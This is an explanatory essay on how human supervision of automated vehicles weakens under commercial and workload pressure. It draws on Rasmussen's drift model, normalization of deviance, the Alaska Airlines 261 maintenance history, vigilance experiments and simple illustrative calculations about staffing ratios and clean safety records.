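# How human supervision of automated vehicles weakens under commercial pressure

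## Who supervises an automated vehicle, and what supervision costs

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least within set conditions such as a mapped district or fair weather. Companies test these systems on public roads, and several in the United States now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. People still supervise the vehicles. Some sit in the vehicle during testing, others work in an office and answer its requests for help, and their managers decide what to do when one of them reports a problem. Automation is supposed to remove the cost of these people's wages, so every company in the field has a reason to employ fewer of them.

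Reducing human supervision is often reasonable, because the system improves until the person in the seat adds little. But a supervisor can also leave, take on more cars or stop paying close attention without anyone working out what protection was lost. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly, according to the SAE chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). From Level 3 up, the automated driving system (ADS) watches the road. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains that a Level 3 user must still be ready to take over on request, perhaps with a few seconds'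 notice, while Levels 4 and 5 need no such person.

An automation level describes what developers intend a system to do, which may be well ahead of what it can do yet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators classified the system as Level 4 by intent, although its safety depended on an employee watching the road. During testing, the crew list is therefore a better guide than the level to who is watching.

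### From a two-person crew to an empty car

In early testing, a vehicle being developed for driverless service carries two employees. The safety driver, or test operator, sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and takes over when needed. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses the formal name "in-vehicle fallback test driver". The second employee sits alongside with a laptop and records anything odd that the software does. SAE recommends a crew of two so that they can share the workload and keep each other attentive, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers*. The NTSB also counted the second employee as a safeguard, because that person might spot a hazard and their presence reminds the driver of the job. The second job is nonetheless easy to cut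 because it looks clerical.

Later the crew shrinks to a single safety driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's testing permits, listed the driver's duties in its January 2026 draft rules, *Express Terms*. The driver must monitor the surroundings, supervise both the vehicle and the automated driving system (ADS), and be able to take over at once. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the driver needs to follow what is happening around the car, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the software reacts to the scene. This is demanding work for someone who never touches the controls when the drive goes well.

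After removing the person from the driver's seat, some programmes keep an employee aboard as a safety monitor, usually in the front passenger seat, who can stop the vehicle or call for help. Some send a chase car, whose crew follows the automated vehicle. The crew can see trouble and reach the scene quickly, but unless the company has given them a remote stop control, they can do nothing in the last seconds before a collision. Some programmes use neither arrangement.

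In fully driverless service, the remaining supervisors work off site. Most of them have no brake pedal, unlike the safety driver, who kept a foot above one.

### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

Remote assistance means that off-site staff answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a course while the ADS keeps driving. Waymo (2024), which runs the largest American robotaxi service, compared it to phoning a friend. When the software meets a confusing scene, it sends a request to a human agent and keeps using its own sensors, both while it waits and after the answer arrives. Waymo added in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle and that the system can reject their advice. At Motional, another developer, agents can draw a line on a screen for the car to follow. Motional says they do not drive the car remotely because that would require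 a connection with no delays or gaps, and no such connection exists.

Remote driving means that off-site staff steer, brake or accelerate the vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards body, notes that this is not driving automation. Tesla permits remote driving at up to 10 miles per hour, the company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an early 2026 investigation of seven developers.

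A remote driver has to attend to one vehicle for as long as the driving lasts, whereas a remote assistant is free between requests and can serve many, so the distinction largely determines what supervision costs. Industry guidance also holds that remote assistance has no safety-critical function, since the vehicle remains responsible for driving safely throughout. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, explained in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that, on that definition, frequent calls for help are a cost problem and the danger is a confused vehicle that does not call. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he is much harsher about how companies use the definition, arguing that it lets them dodge accountability for removing safety drivers too early. No definition can settle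 whether he is right about their motives, but if a remote assistant's bad advice can send a car into a dangerous manoeuvre, the assistant has a safety role regardless of how the job is defined.

### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority or information, as when an automated vehicle requests help from a remote assistant. Workers also escalate problems to managers. A safety driver might report that the car brakes late at one junction, or that a colleague uses a phone on shift. Companies, in turn, escalate problems to regulators. California's current rules, which the state's DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that stop and cannot continue, as well as collisions.

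The number of escalations through each channel can fall for bad reasons. Engineers can adjust the software so that it sends fewer requests. A test driver may learn that reports delay the launch and annoy the boss, and so report less. A company may answer a regulator's question narrowly and leave out the part that matters. Escalations also fall when the system improves, so a low count alone does little to show which of these has happened.

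### The price of one person per car

A robotaxi with a safety driver has one paid person in it, just as an ordinary taxi does, but it also needs sensors, computers and engineers. Its labour therefore can't cost less than a taxi's until the safety driver is removed. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical study of staffing, plots the number of remote operators that a growing driverless fleet would need against a straight line of one person per vehicle, which represents both conventional taxis and cars with safety drivers. The driverless fleet saves labour to the extent that it needs fewer operators than vehicles.

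Testing costs more than one wage per car. According to the NTSB, Uber's operation in Tempe had 40 test vehicles, 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors at the time of the crash there, which is more than six operators per car. Shift work explains much of this ratio, since keeping one seat occupied day and night takes 168 hours a week, or over four full-time jobs before allowing for breaks. American vehicles run for about 101 billion hours a year, according to survey data in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), and paying one supervisor for each of those hours would mean about 50 million full-time jobs. The same paper found no jurisdiction that required one remote operator per vehicle, and it projected substantial savings where a few people supervise a large fleet.

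Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how few people a fleet needs from the rate of requests and the time each one takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and each makes one three-minute request for help every ten hours. That makes 100 requests an hour, which keeps five people busy on average, but five would not be enough because requests bunch by chance. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* sets the number of staff so that demand exceeds it with a probability of 0.001. If requests arrive independently, the invented fleet would need 13 people to meet that standard. A fleet of 10,000 cars would need a little over 70, rather than the 130 that simple proportion would give. Larger fleets need fewer people per car for the same quality of service, so a rising number of cars per person does not prove neglect.

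Requests do not always arrive independently. A power cut that turns off the traffic lights can stop hundreds of cars within a minute, and 13 people cannot answer 300 requests at once. The study has "batches" in its title because requests can arrive in groups. On ordinary days, the staff needed for such a surge appear to be idle, so a manager looking for savings will consider cutting them first.

Investors also watch the ratio of assistants to vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles. Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat 70 people oversee its 3000 vehicle fleet* reposted a passage in which the newsletter Understanding AI called the number surprisingly small and said it mattered to the company's commercial viability.

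Launch dates, mileage targets and promises to investors add to the pressure from labour cost. A public launch date sets a deadline for removing the safety driver, whether or not there is enough evidence by then that the car is safe without one. Mileage targets encourage companies to put one person in each car instead of two, because the same staff can then run twice as many cars and collect the miles in half the time. Uber gave a similar reason for moving to one operator per car in autumn 2017, saying the change allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road. Investors have usually been promised a car with nobody in it. A company can meet that promise by moving the supervisor to a chase car or an office, where the person is less visible but also less able to prevent a crash.

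### Present but not watching

A safety driver can be in the seat and still miss hazards, so headcount is only part of supervision. Automation complacency is insufficient checking of an automated system, typically because it rarely fails and the driver comes to trust it. The vigilance decrement is the decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. A long shift in a reliable prototype makes both more likely.

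Safety redundancy is an extra layer of protection, such as a second crew member or an automatic emergency brake, that can prevent harm when another layer fails. Safety culture is the set of shared values, attitudes and skills that shapes how an organisation handles risk. One sign of it is whether a test driver who admits to struggling with a long shift gets a shorter one or a bad review.

### Drift or planned removal

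Planned removal means withdrawing a human supervisor after a documented judgement that the system is safe without one. Drift is a gradual change in working practice that reduces a safety margin without anyone deciding to accept the added risk. An empty driver's seat could result from either, and four questions help to tell them apart.

1. Did anyone assess the risk beforehand? The assessment has to cover what the supervisor did in practice, including the informal parts of the job. A memo showing that the budget works does not count.
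2. Did something replace the lost protection? Better note-taking software replaces a second crew member's typing. It does not replace a second pair of eyes.
3. Does the company measure the result, against a threshold that it chose in advance? All seven developers in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. They may well track it internally, but outsiders cannot check.
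4. Can the company reverse the step? That takes trained people still on the payroll and vehicles that a human can still control, as well as managers willing to lose a launch date.

These questions overlap with the work of a safety management system (SMS), a company-wide set of policies, risk assessments, checks and training. The NTSB describes an SMS as including risk management, used to decide whether new protections are necessary, and safety assurance, used to keep testing whether the existing ones work.

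Rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require a version of planned removal, in which a manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. If problems arise, the DMV can limit a fleet's size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it runs, so the decision to pull back is not the company's alone.

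Meeting the mileage floor of 50,000 miles without a serious crash is almost no evidence about fatal risk, because American roads see a little more than one death per 100 million miles of driving. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from the safety case, which describes the operation as it stood when the company wrote it. Suppose the company based its safety case on one remote assistant for every 20 cars, and two years later, after several small increases, each assistant covers 50. The company planned the original removal of the safety driver. If nobody reopened the analysis as the ratio rose, the later loss of supervision was drift, even if no one has yet come to harm.

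## Theory: why cost and workload pressure weaken supervision

A company can go from 20 cars per remote assistant to 50 in several small steps without anyone feeling that they are taking a risk. Safety researchers described this pattern in shipping, aviation and heavy industry long before robotaxis existed. In the best-known account, *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen asked why severe accidents kept happening despite so much effort to make designs safer.

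Rasmussen distrusted the usual explanation for accidents, human error, which accident reviews often gave as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. Written instructions leave many choices open, and the people who write them cannot foresee every local condition or the other tasks a worker has at the time. In practice, nobody follows them to the letter. Civil servants who want to bring an office to a halt do so by following the rules exactly. After any accident, then, an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule, often by doing what everyone else did. Rasmussen wanted to know how the usual practice had developed.

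### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen modelled work as a space with three boundaries, within which people can choose how they work. An organisation that crosses the boundary of economic failure cannot cover its costs. People who are pushed past the boundary of unacceptable workload cannot or will not do the job. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and crossing it irreversibly may result in an accident. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied the model to hospitals and called an organisation's current position in the space its "operating point".

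A robotaxi developer fails economically when investors stop funding it. It might reach the workload boundary when night shifts are so long that safety drivers quit, or when remote assistants cannot keep up with requests. It crosses the safety boundary when supervisors no longer catch enough of the software's mistakes.

Managers push the operating point away from economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost. Workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do what managers ask. Rasmussen described these pressures as a cost gradient and an effort gradient, which together move work towards the safety boundary. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a Surfing Complexity blog post on the model, presents the effort gradient as resistance to ever larger piles of work, so it does not imply laziness. For example, a remote assistant who gets a request every minute might find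 that the car's suggested route is nearly always fine. Approving it after a glance keeps the queue short, which suits both the assistant and the manager.

The movement is irregular because workers keep varying their methods as conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian movement, the random jitter of molecules in a gas. For example, one safety driver might rest her hands in her lap on an empty road, and another might skip a check at the start of a shift because the car drove well the day before. Most of these variations do no harm, but people tend to repeat the ones that save money or effort, so over time their methods shift toward saving both.

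The warnings that might counter cost and workload pressure are weak. A finance department notices an overspent budget within the month, and an overworked person is tired the same evening, but someone who has moved too close to the safety boundary usually learns nothing because the shift ends normally. Rasmussen's diagram has an extra line for where people believe the safety boundary is because, as Surfing Complexity explains, nobody knows exactly where the real one is. Brooker (2014), a software engineer, adds that the boundary is not a single clean line. A safety driver who copes with ten hours on a quiet suburban loop may not cope with six hours downtown in the rain.

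### Why layered defences decay

Rasmussen observed that when one of several redundant layers of protection fails, the others still hold, so the failure has no immediate visible effect and may go unnoticed. He concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time where cost pressure dominates.

A manager who looks only at outcomes can miss a large decline in supervision. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safety driver misses 1 in 100 of the software's dangerous mistakes, and an automatic emergency brake, which works independently of the driver, misses 1 in 10. Together they let through 1 mistake in 1,000. If the driver becomes inattentive and misses 1 in 10, they let through 1 in 100. The risk has grown tenfold, but the share of dangerous mistakes that end without harm has fallen only from 99.9% to 99%.

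How far one manager can safely reduce supervision also depends on what others have already changed. An operations manager might double the number of cars per remote assistant because a safety monitor still rides in each car. A few months later, another department might withdraw the monitors because remote assistants are available. Either change might be tolerable alone, but together they could cross a safety limit that neither manager could see from their own position.

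Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. His causal tree of the accident has two main branches. In one, equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and too many passengers made the ship less stable. In the other, managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the crew changed their docking procedure. Time pressure, standing orders and the crew's working patterns encouraged unsafe shortcuts. The people who made these decisions worked in different places and at different times. Each was trying to economise, and none could see the whole tree. Uber's switch to one operator per car before the Tempe crash could be a branch in a similar tree.

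Rasmussen went further and argued that if an extra precaution had blocked the event that triggered such an accident, another event would very likely have triggered it later. One shipwreck cannot establish that. An analyst who works backwards from a wreck will find only decisions that contributed to it. The tree shows convincingly that many people in separate jobs can use up a safety margin without any of them knowing how much the others have used, but it does not by itself show that cost drove each decision.

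### Three remedies

Better brakes or shorter shifts widen the safety margin, but Rasmussen expected people to adapt and use up the extra margin. He mentioned radar and anti-lock brakes in connection with risk homeostasis, the idea that people adjust their behaviour until the risk returns to the level they are used to. A robotaxi company that fits a better emergency brake might then lengthen its safety drivers' shifts. The result can be worse than before if the new system fails with less warning or leaves less time to recover. Brooker points out that successful operation also makes a margin look too conservative, which gives managers a reason to reduce it.

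Safety campaigns are the next remedy. They create a counter-gradient, a push against the pressures to cut cost and effort. Rasmussen accepted that they could work, but only while they continue, because those pressures are a permanent part of the job. If a company holds a month of safety briefings and then returns to weekly mileage targets, the targets will influence behaviour for the rest of the year.

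Rasmussen thought it more promising to find the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to workers and let workers practise near them. Workers could then keep adapting, with the information they need to do so safely. He also thought this approach could be cheaper, because working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably.

Before a nuclear or chemical plant opens, he wrote, engineers predict its risk from stated assumptions. Once the authorities accept the prediction, those assumptions become the specifications for running the plant. A robotaxi company could treat the assumptions in its safety case the same way. If the safety case assumes 20 cars per remote assistant, the control room can display the current number beside the limit, and staff can rehearse what to do when it reaches 21, such as perhaps holding cars at the depot.

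Somebody has to find the boundary before a control room can display it. Rasmussen considered this feasible for tightly engineered plants and called it a research issue for less structured work. City driving is closer to less structured work, since much of the danger comes from what other road users do. A control room can therefore display only an assumed limit, and the true one may be higher or lower. An assumed limit is still useful if changing it requires a signature and a reason, because managers then have to notice that they are changing it.

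### How small departures become normal

Rasmussen's model explains why work moves, but it explains less about how competent people come to regard the new position as normal. Cook and Rasmussen added a marginal boundary, which marks how close to danger an organisation is willing to work. When people notice that they have crossed it, they normally hurry back. Sometimes, though, they cross it deliberately, nothing happens, and the organisation moves the boundary outward to match its practice. Cook and Rasmussen call these crossings "flirting with the margin". The boundary moves back in after a well-publicised accident, then gradually outward again during a long period without one.

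The sociologist Diane Vaughan called such a process "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986 with seven people aboard. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe return made it easier to classify that damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan stressed that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures.

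*Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a 2024 paper on patient safety, describes the same sequence in terms of escalation. Staff report near misses, thin staffing or failing equipment. If no patient is harmed, the poor practice continues and eventually becomes normal. The early reports get through, but nobody acts on them. A test driver who has reported late braking at the same junction six times may well not report it again.

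Scott Snook's theory of practical drift, published in 2000, concerns coordination between groups. He studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises his argument that local units adapt the rules to their own circumstances and gradually depart from the central design. Each group's version may work well until the groups suddenly have to work together. For example, software engineers might reduce the number of help requests because they assume that remote assistants are scanning the fleet map for stuck cars, while the assistants have stopped looking at the map because they assume that a car in trouble will call.

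Such departures can continue for years because of the engineering margin. *The Safety Space and Practical Drift* (Baron, 2016) describes aviation as a range from normal performance to an accident, with a space between them that is fortunately quite wide. A crew can move a long way across this space without consequence, and so learn nothing from doing it.

Sidney Dekker, a researcher in human factors, took the whole industry as his unit, including its regulator. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, defined drift into failure as a slow, incremental movement towards the edge of the safety envelope, driven by scarcity and competition. His case was Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. A large screw that moved the horizontal tail had lost the thread that held it in its nut. Mechanics were supposed to grease the assembly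 and, less often, to measure how much its thread had worn. Dekker traced how the intervals between these jobs grew:

| Period | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
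| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

The greasing interval grew at least sevenfold, though no single step was dramatic and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. Each extension started from the previous interval rather than from the original advice, so nobody had to justify the total increase. A series of approvals therefore does not prove planned removal. A company could approve 25 cars per assistant because 22 had worked, and later 28 because 25 had worked, without returning to the analysis that supported 20.

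The airline's last change to the greasing schedule, in 1996, is the most instructive for setting staffing rules. It replaced a count of flight hours with a calendar interval of eight months, so the aircraft could fly more between greasings without anyone altering the schedule. A rule that requires four remote assistants on every shift has the same flaw, because the number of assistants per car falls whenever the fleet grows.

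Dekker described the cause as a feedback imbalance. An airline can immediately measure the hours and money that a longer maintenance interval saves, but nobody can easily measure how much safety it has given up. If the aircraft lands safely, people infer that the decision was safe, although they may just have been lucky.

Dekker also doubted that incident reports could do much more for very safe industries, because their accidents grow out of ordinary work that nobody thinks worth reporting. Skipping a wear check at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident before 1985, but by 1996 the official schedule no longer required that check. The mechanic who last greased the accident aircraft wore a head lamp because he did the job in the dark, through small access panels, and he had no reason to report conditions that he met every time.

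Investigators found no sign in the wreck that anyone had greased the screw adequately at the previous interval, so it might have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. That looks like the sort of ordinary maintenance failure that Dekker wanted to look beyond, but it fits with his explanation because longer intervals increased the effect of a missed greasing. One missed greasing would have left the screw without fresh grease for about 700 hours when the interval was 350 hours, compared with about 5,100 hours under the interval in use by 1996.

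### Simulating the model

In 2021, Morrison and Wears used Rasmussen's account to build a system dynamics model, which is a set of equations for quantities that change one another over time. The model represents an organisation under pressure to improve its performance. Their simulations reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen had described in a variety of scenarios, including the drift of the accepted boundary and "flirting with the margin". They also used the model to look for ways to make such an organisation safer.

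A much smaller model, with invented numbers, can show how the feedback works. Each remote assistant can safely supervise 60 cars, but the company does not know this and starts with an accepted limit of 20. Every quarter, managers under cost pressure assign each assistant 10% more cars than the accepted limit. After a quarter without a crash, the company moves its limit halfway towards the number each assistant actually supervised.

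In the first quarter, each assistant supervises 22 cars. Nothing goes wrong, so the company raises its limit to 21, and the actual number rises to about 23. This is a reinforcing loop, in which each quarter without a crash leads to a higher limit and more cars per assistant. The actual number passes 60 in the sixth year, although the company never exceeds its own limit by more than 10%. The model also has a balancing loop, in which the company tightens the limit after a crash, but this has no effect until a crash happens. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 20 per quarter once the number passes 60, the average wait for one is another five years.

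Halving the pressure, so that managers exceed the limit by 5%, only delays the crossing to the eleventh year. Fixing the limit at 20 prevents it, because the actual number then stays at 22. In this model, whether the limit rises to match practice matters more than how far managers exceed it. Cook and Rasmussen likewise named relatively fixed marginal boundaries as a hallmark of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents.

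A simulation of this kind can show that the forces Rasmussen described are sufficient to produce drift, and Morrison and Wears's results support that. But the modeller chose the rules that make the limit move, so the simulation can't show that real companies behave this way. To turn the small model into evidence about real companies, someone would have to record how often they raise their limits after a quiet quarter, and by how much.

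The small model also leaves out sudden jumps. Cook and Rasmussen studied hospitals that had filled every bed and so had no slack. In one case, surgeons had nearly finished an operation, but the patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient in recovery was waiting for a bed in intensive care, a patient in intensive care was waiting for a bed on a ward, and a man on the ward was ready to go home but waiting for a relative to collect him. Because there was no spare bed anywhere in that chain, something as small as a relative's late arrival moved the whole hospital closer to an accident.

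Cook and Rasmussen borrowed the term "going solid" for this state from nuclear engineers, who use it for a boiler that has filled completely with water and become hard to control. A remote assistance centre can reach the same state if its managers remove every idle minute. Ten extra requests from a closed street would be a nuisance in a centre with two spare people, but in a full one they delay the answer to a car that has stopped across a railway line on the other side of the city. Drift of this sort does little visible harm on an average day, so average response times would be a poor way to detect it.

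### How little a clean record proves

Drift continues because people take an uneventful period as evidence of safety, but that evidence can be weak. Suppose an automated vehicle makes a mistake that a human must correct to prevent harm once every 10,000 miles. Harm then occurs on average once per million miles if the supervisor misses 1% of these mistakes, and once per 200,000 miles if the supervisor misses 5%.

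Now let the car drive 50,000 miles. The expected number of harmful events is 0.05 with the attentive supervisor and 0.25 with the inattentive one. When events are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is *e* raised to the power of minus the expected number, where *e* is about 2.718:

- With 1% missed, the chance of a clean record is *e*^−0.05, or about 95%.
- With 5% missed, it is *e*^−0.25, or about 78%.

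So a supervisor who is five times worse still has a clean record more than three times out of four. If a manager starts out thinking a supervisor is equally likely to be attentive or five times worse, then after 50,000 clean miles the manager should think there is a 55% chance that the supervisor is attentive.

Tracking supervisors over more miles makes it only slowly easier to tell attentive ones from inattentive ones. An inattentive supervisor would need to cover about 600,000 miles before the chance of a clean record fell to 5%. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The attentive supervisor would have a 45% chance of at least one harmful event over that distance, so requiring a clean record would fail many good supervisors too.

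The inference is harder when the supervisor's performance drifts as the miles accumulate. Suppose the share of rescues the supervisor misses rises from 1% to 5% over five periods of 50,000 miles, one percentage point at a time. The expected number of harmful events over the 250,000 miles is 0.75, so about 47% of programmes that let supervision deteriorate this way would finish without one. In each period after the first, their managers could have cited the previous period as proof that nothing was wrong.

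Inattention is much easier to detect in a large fleet's accident record. If 100 cars drive 50,000 miles each, the company should expect about 5 harmful events with attentive supervisors and 25 with inattentive ones. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of attentive supervision mainly in small test programmes, in the first months after a change, and for the rarest and worst outcomes. In large fleets, however, the software improves at the same time, which can hide a decline in supervision. If the car comes to need rescue only once every 50,000 miles while supervisors go from missing 1% to missing 5%, the rate of harm stays at one per million miles, and the inattention does not show up in the accident statistics.

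### Hindsight, measurement and useful adaptation

Most of the cases behind the theory come from accident investigations, which invites hindsight bias. Once people know that something went wrong, the warning signs look more obvious than they were. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* calls it a seemingly universal truth that early warning signals come to light after a major accident, but an equally determined search of a company that had no accident might well turn up just as many. Dekker's paper follows one part on one aircraft type. Airlines extend maintenance intervals for many parts, often with good reason, and without knowing how those extensions turned out, a reader cannot tell whether a growing interval is a danger sign or routine.

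Dekker criticised investigators for listing failures that nobody could have recognised as failures at the time, and he tried to show why each decision had made sense to the people who took it. This is fairer to them, but it does not supply the missing comparison. The better defence against the charge of hindsight is that some of the evidence was recorded before the accident in 2000. The greasing interval, for example, had reached about 2,550 hours by 1996. Hindsight can distort the judgement that this change was reckless, but not the recorded fact that it happened. The cases therefore give much stronger support to the claim that practice shifts over time than to the claim that these shifts cause accidents.

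Critics can also object that the boundary is invisible, so nobody can measure the distance to it. Cook and Rasmussen conceded that only accidents show unambiguously where it is, and they noted that few research results existed on tracking an organisation's movements. Fifteen years later, *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* (2020) still described finding adequate leading indicators (measures that warn of harm before it occurs) as a challenge.

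Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals in software systems are shares of a whole, so when one rises, another must fall. Standard methods for detecting anomalies can then mistake a harmless trade-off for growing risk. For example, if remote assistants spend a larger share of their time on blocked roads, the share they spend on confused cars falls even if the number of confused cars stays the same. Krasnovsky adds that software systems change their structure so often that a fixed set of measurements goes out of date before the rare event occurs. Automated vehicles receive frequent software updates, so they probably have this problem too.

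Defenders can answer that people can observe the direction of drift without knowing exactly where the boundary is. A company knows how many cars each assistant covers and how long its test drivers' shifts last. Cook and Rasmussen also proposed finding out whether people in an organisation agree on how close to the margin they are working, and treated wide disagreement as an obstacle to safety in itself. If managers think an assistant handles 10 requests an hour and the assistants say 25, at least one group is wrong about the operating point. These answers are sound but incomplete, because a rising number of cars per assistant is movement towards the boundary only if the boundary has not moved, and better software moves it outward.

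The strongest objection is that adaptation usually helps. Rasmussen himself observed that nuclear operators who depart from formal rules often act rationally, given their workload and the time available. A safety driver who always takes over early at one awkward junction may be departing from a test plan that requires her to let the car handle it, but she may also be preventing a crash. If researchers call such a habit drift only when it leads to an accident, and expertise otherwise, the label adds no information beyond the fact that an accident happened.

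To avoid this, a defender needs a way to classify the habit before anyone knows the outcome, and one way is to ask what the habit relies on. Taking over early leaves all the other protections in place. Looking away because the emergency brake has always worked gives up one protection in reliance on another, so it fails if the brake fails. This test will not settle every case, but two people could apply it to a video recording without knowing whether the trip ended in a collision.

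### What would count against the theory

Rasmussen's model can accommodate either outcome, because researchers can attribute shrinking margins to the gradients and steady margins to a counter-gradient. To test the theory, they would have to measure the gradients and counter-gradients beforehand. They could record a company's cash position, launch dates and workload, along with whatever it does to resist these pressures, such as setting fixed limits or employing independent safety staff. The theory would then imply that margins shrink fastest where pressure is high and resistance is low. If supervision held steady for years in such companies, that would be evidence against the theory.

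The theory could also fail if drift is real but does not help to explain crashes. Researchers might find, for example, that supervision had weakened equally in companies that had serious crashes and in similar companies that had none. Other theories might then explain the crashes better. *It's time to step it up*, a 2020 paper on healthcare investigations, describes normal accident theory, which attributes danger to how complex a system is and how tightly its parts depend on one another. On that view, a company with plenty of money and no deadline could still have a disaster because its remote assistance, mapping and driving software interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

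Automated vehicles are unusually suitable for such comparisons because a test car can record where it went, when the driver took over and, with a camera in the cabin, where the driver was looking. Nobody required MD-80 mechanics to record the wear they measured, so no one could have tracked the thread's wear over time. Analysts who did not know which programmes later had crashes could examine the cars' records for signs of drift, which would remove most of the hindsight bias. Counting near misses in the months before each crash could also test Dekker's claim that serious accidents in very safe systems happen without preceding incidents.

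Cost pressure might also be the wrong explanation. If safety drivers stopped paying attention just as quickly in a programme with no launch date and generous staffing, the cause would be the task of watching a reliable machine, and removing deadlines would not make them more attentive. Experimenters can study that possibility directly because laboratory volunteers are not under commercial pressure.

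## Laboratory experiments on people watching automation

During the Second World War, Allied radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay searched their screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more and more blips the longer they watched, according to *Workload Transition*, a National Academies book. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

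In Norman Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, a volunteer sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Occasionally the pointer made a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. Double steps were equally common in every half hour, so only the time on watch changed. Volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. They also became slower to respond. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and it appeared without any commercial pressure.

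Mackworth found that people did better with shorter watches, with breaks, or when someone told them how they were doing. If safety drivers alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, a company has to pay two of them for every seat. Cost pressure can therefore worsen the decline in vigilance by leading companies to cut breaks, even if it doesn't cause the decline.

### Why steady automation gets less attention

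A safety driver watches a machine that handles nearly everything itself, and so learns what to expect of it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how that experience affects people's checking of the machine. In their study, 24 people with no pilot training used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system dealt with engine faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the participants had to catch any that the automation missed.

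For some participants, the automation handled a constant number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of the 16 or 9 of the 16. For others, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation caught roughly a third of the faults it missed, while those with variable automation caught about four-fifths.

The experiment showed an effect of consistency, which is slightly different from reliability. People have a reason to keep checking a system that sometimes gets worse. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo tested reliability directly in 2007 by comparing systems that were 87% and 98% reliable, and found that people monitored the more reliable one less well.

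Part of the explanation is that ignoring a sign of failure can be sensible when failures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is 50 times as likely to approach a junction a little fast when its software has failed as when it is working. If the software fails at 1 junction in 1,000, the chance that it has failed when the car approaches fast is about 5%. After an update that cuts failures to 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A safety driver who takes over whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1% will act before the update and wait after it, despite seeing the same thing both times.

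Drivers pay less attention when failures are rare, because each look at the road takes effort and almost never reveals anything they need to do. They also get less practice at recognising failures and less feedback about the ones they miss.

Better software can still make up for worse watching, but it is a mistake to assume that the driver's miss rate has stayed the same. Suppose an update cuts failures from 1,000 to 100, while the driver goes from missing 5% of them to missing 30%. Missed failures would fall from 50 to 30, but a safety case based on the old 5% rate would predict only 5.

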